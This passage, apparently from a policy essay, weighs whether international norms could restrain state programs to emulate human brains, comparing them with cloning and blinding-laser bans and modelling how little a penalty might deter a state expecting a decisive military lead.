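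Some of the conditions that helped these norms also apply to emulation. The first attempts would probably harm someone who had not agreed to the risk, many people would find the idea disturbing, and the benefits are uncertain. In both cases, there is also another way to get much of the benefit. Parents can often avoid passing on a genetic disease by screening embryos, and a government can use AI for much of the work it might want from an emulation.

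The most important difference from cloning is military value. No army needed cloned babies, but an emulated weapons designer would be useful to any army if the dominance premise were true. The Soviet Union built up Biopreparat, its biological weapons program, in breach of a treaty it had signed. Governments do sometimes ban technologies with military uses. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had made them a standard weapon. But those lasers offered a small advantage, and armies had many other ways to disable an enemy.

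Enforcement would also be harder, because an emulation could stay inside a military data center, whereas any genetics laboratory could check a child for physical evidence of cloning or editing. The offender would probably be a state, which would not prosecute itself, because a lone scientist could not afford to emulate a human brain.

### Whether early rules would hold

There is a good case for agreeing on rules before anyone has a lead, because no government would have to give up an advantage and no company would have a product to defend. Race models give some support to this, because rivals in these models take fewer risks when nobody knows who is ahead. Non-binding principles can also lead to binding law. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI helped inspire the European Union's AI Act.

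Early rules can miss their target, however. Legislators in Chile and Montana protected brain activity because existing devices measured it. A treaty written today might similarly ban one scanning method and leave out whatever method eventually works.

The more serious objection is that norms restrain only the scrupulous. A state that obeyed them would slow down while a less careful rival carried on in secret. The earlier worked decision gives a rough idea of how little a penalty might matter to such a rival. Let q be the chance that a lead is decisive, r the chance that outsiders expose the program, and F the penalty in billions of dollars, including lost trade and scientific cooperation. With the other figures unchanged, the state would start a $300 billion program if

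2,500q > 300 + rF

Without a penalty, q has to be above 12 percent. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a program with 5,000 informed staff would have a 34 percent chance of exposure over 20 years. If exposure brought a $50 billion penalty, the threshold would rise only to 12.7 percent, and even certain exposure would raise it only to 14 percent. A norm might therefore sway a government that was already unsure, but it would hardly affect one that thought a lead was 80 percent likely to be decisive.

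Restraining scrupulous people could still matter, because an emulation program would need many of the few hundred specialists in the field. If most of them refused to work on secret human scans, the state would have to train replacements. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since only Rotblat resigned when it became clear that Germany had no bomb. But its scientists had joined during a war and had no established norm to cite for refusing. Brain researchers could adopt one now, while refusing would require no sacrifice.

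Rules on how to run a program would also be easier to keep than a ban on having one. A state with many willing donors could agree to scan only people who had died naturally, and to let each donor consult an independent adviser with a security clearance. It could meet both conditions without giving up secrecy or losing its place in the race, unless it insisted on scanning one particular expert.
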